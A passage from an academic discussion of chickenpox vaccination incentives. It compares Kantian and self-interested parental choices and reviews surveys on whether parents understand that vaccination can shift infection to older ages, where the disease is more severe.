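Kantian parents would instead choose the coverage they would want for everyone. At a vaccine cost of 2, they would prefer 87.5% coverage to none. At a cost of 3, they would prefer that nobody vaccinate, while self-interested parents could remain at 78.7% coverage. De Donder and colleagues' proof that Kantian coverage is higher than Nash coverage does not apply here, because it assumes that other people's vaccination always makes an unvaccinated child safer.

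No study appears to have tested whether people vaccinate less when they understand the age shift. In the laboratory games, young and elderly players have different infection costs, but vaccination in one round does not delay anyone's infection to an older, more dangerous age. The surveys in Israel and the six countries concern polio and measles, and their models leave out the age shift.

It is also unclear how many parents know that vaccinating one child can delay infection in another until an age when chickenpox is more severe. Chickenpox parties suggest that some parents know the disease is worse in adults, but they may not know that vaccination can cause this delay. The Dutch survey tested whether parents knew how infectious and how common chickenpox is, and how often it leads to hospitalisation or death, but not how its severity varies with age. Only 6% of parents correctly answered a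 question about the link between chickenpox and shingles, so few are likely to have considered the less familiar effects of vaccination on other people.

Parents who think of others seem to assume that vaccinating their child helps other people. In the Swedish survey, 43% of parents who had vaccinated their child gave concern for the wider population as a reason. But only 15% of the children who had not had chickenpox had started or completed vaccination, and in the simple model, one more vaccination at such low coverage would do other people more harm than good in the long run.
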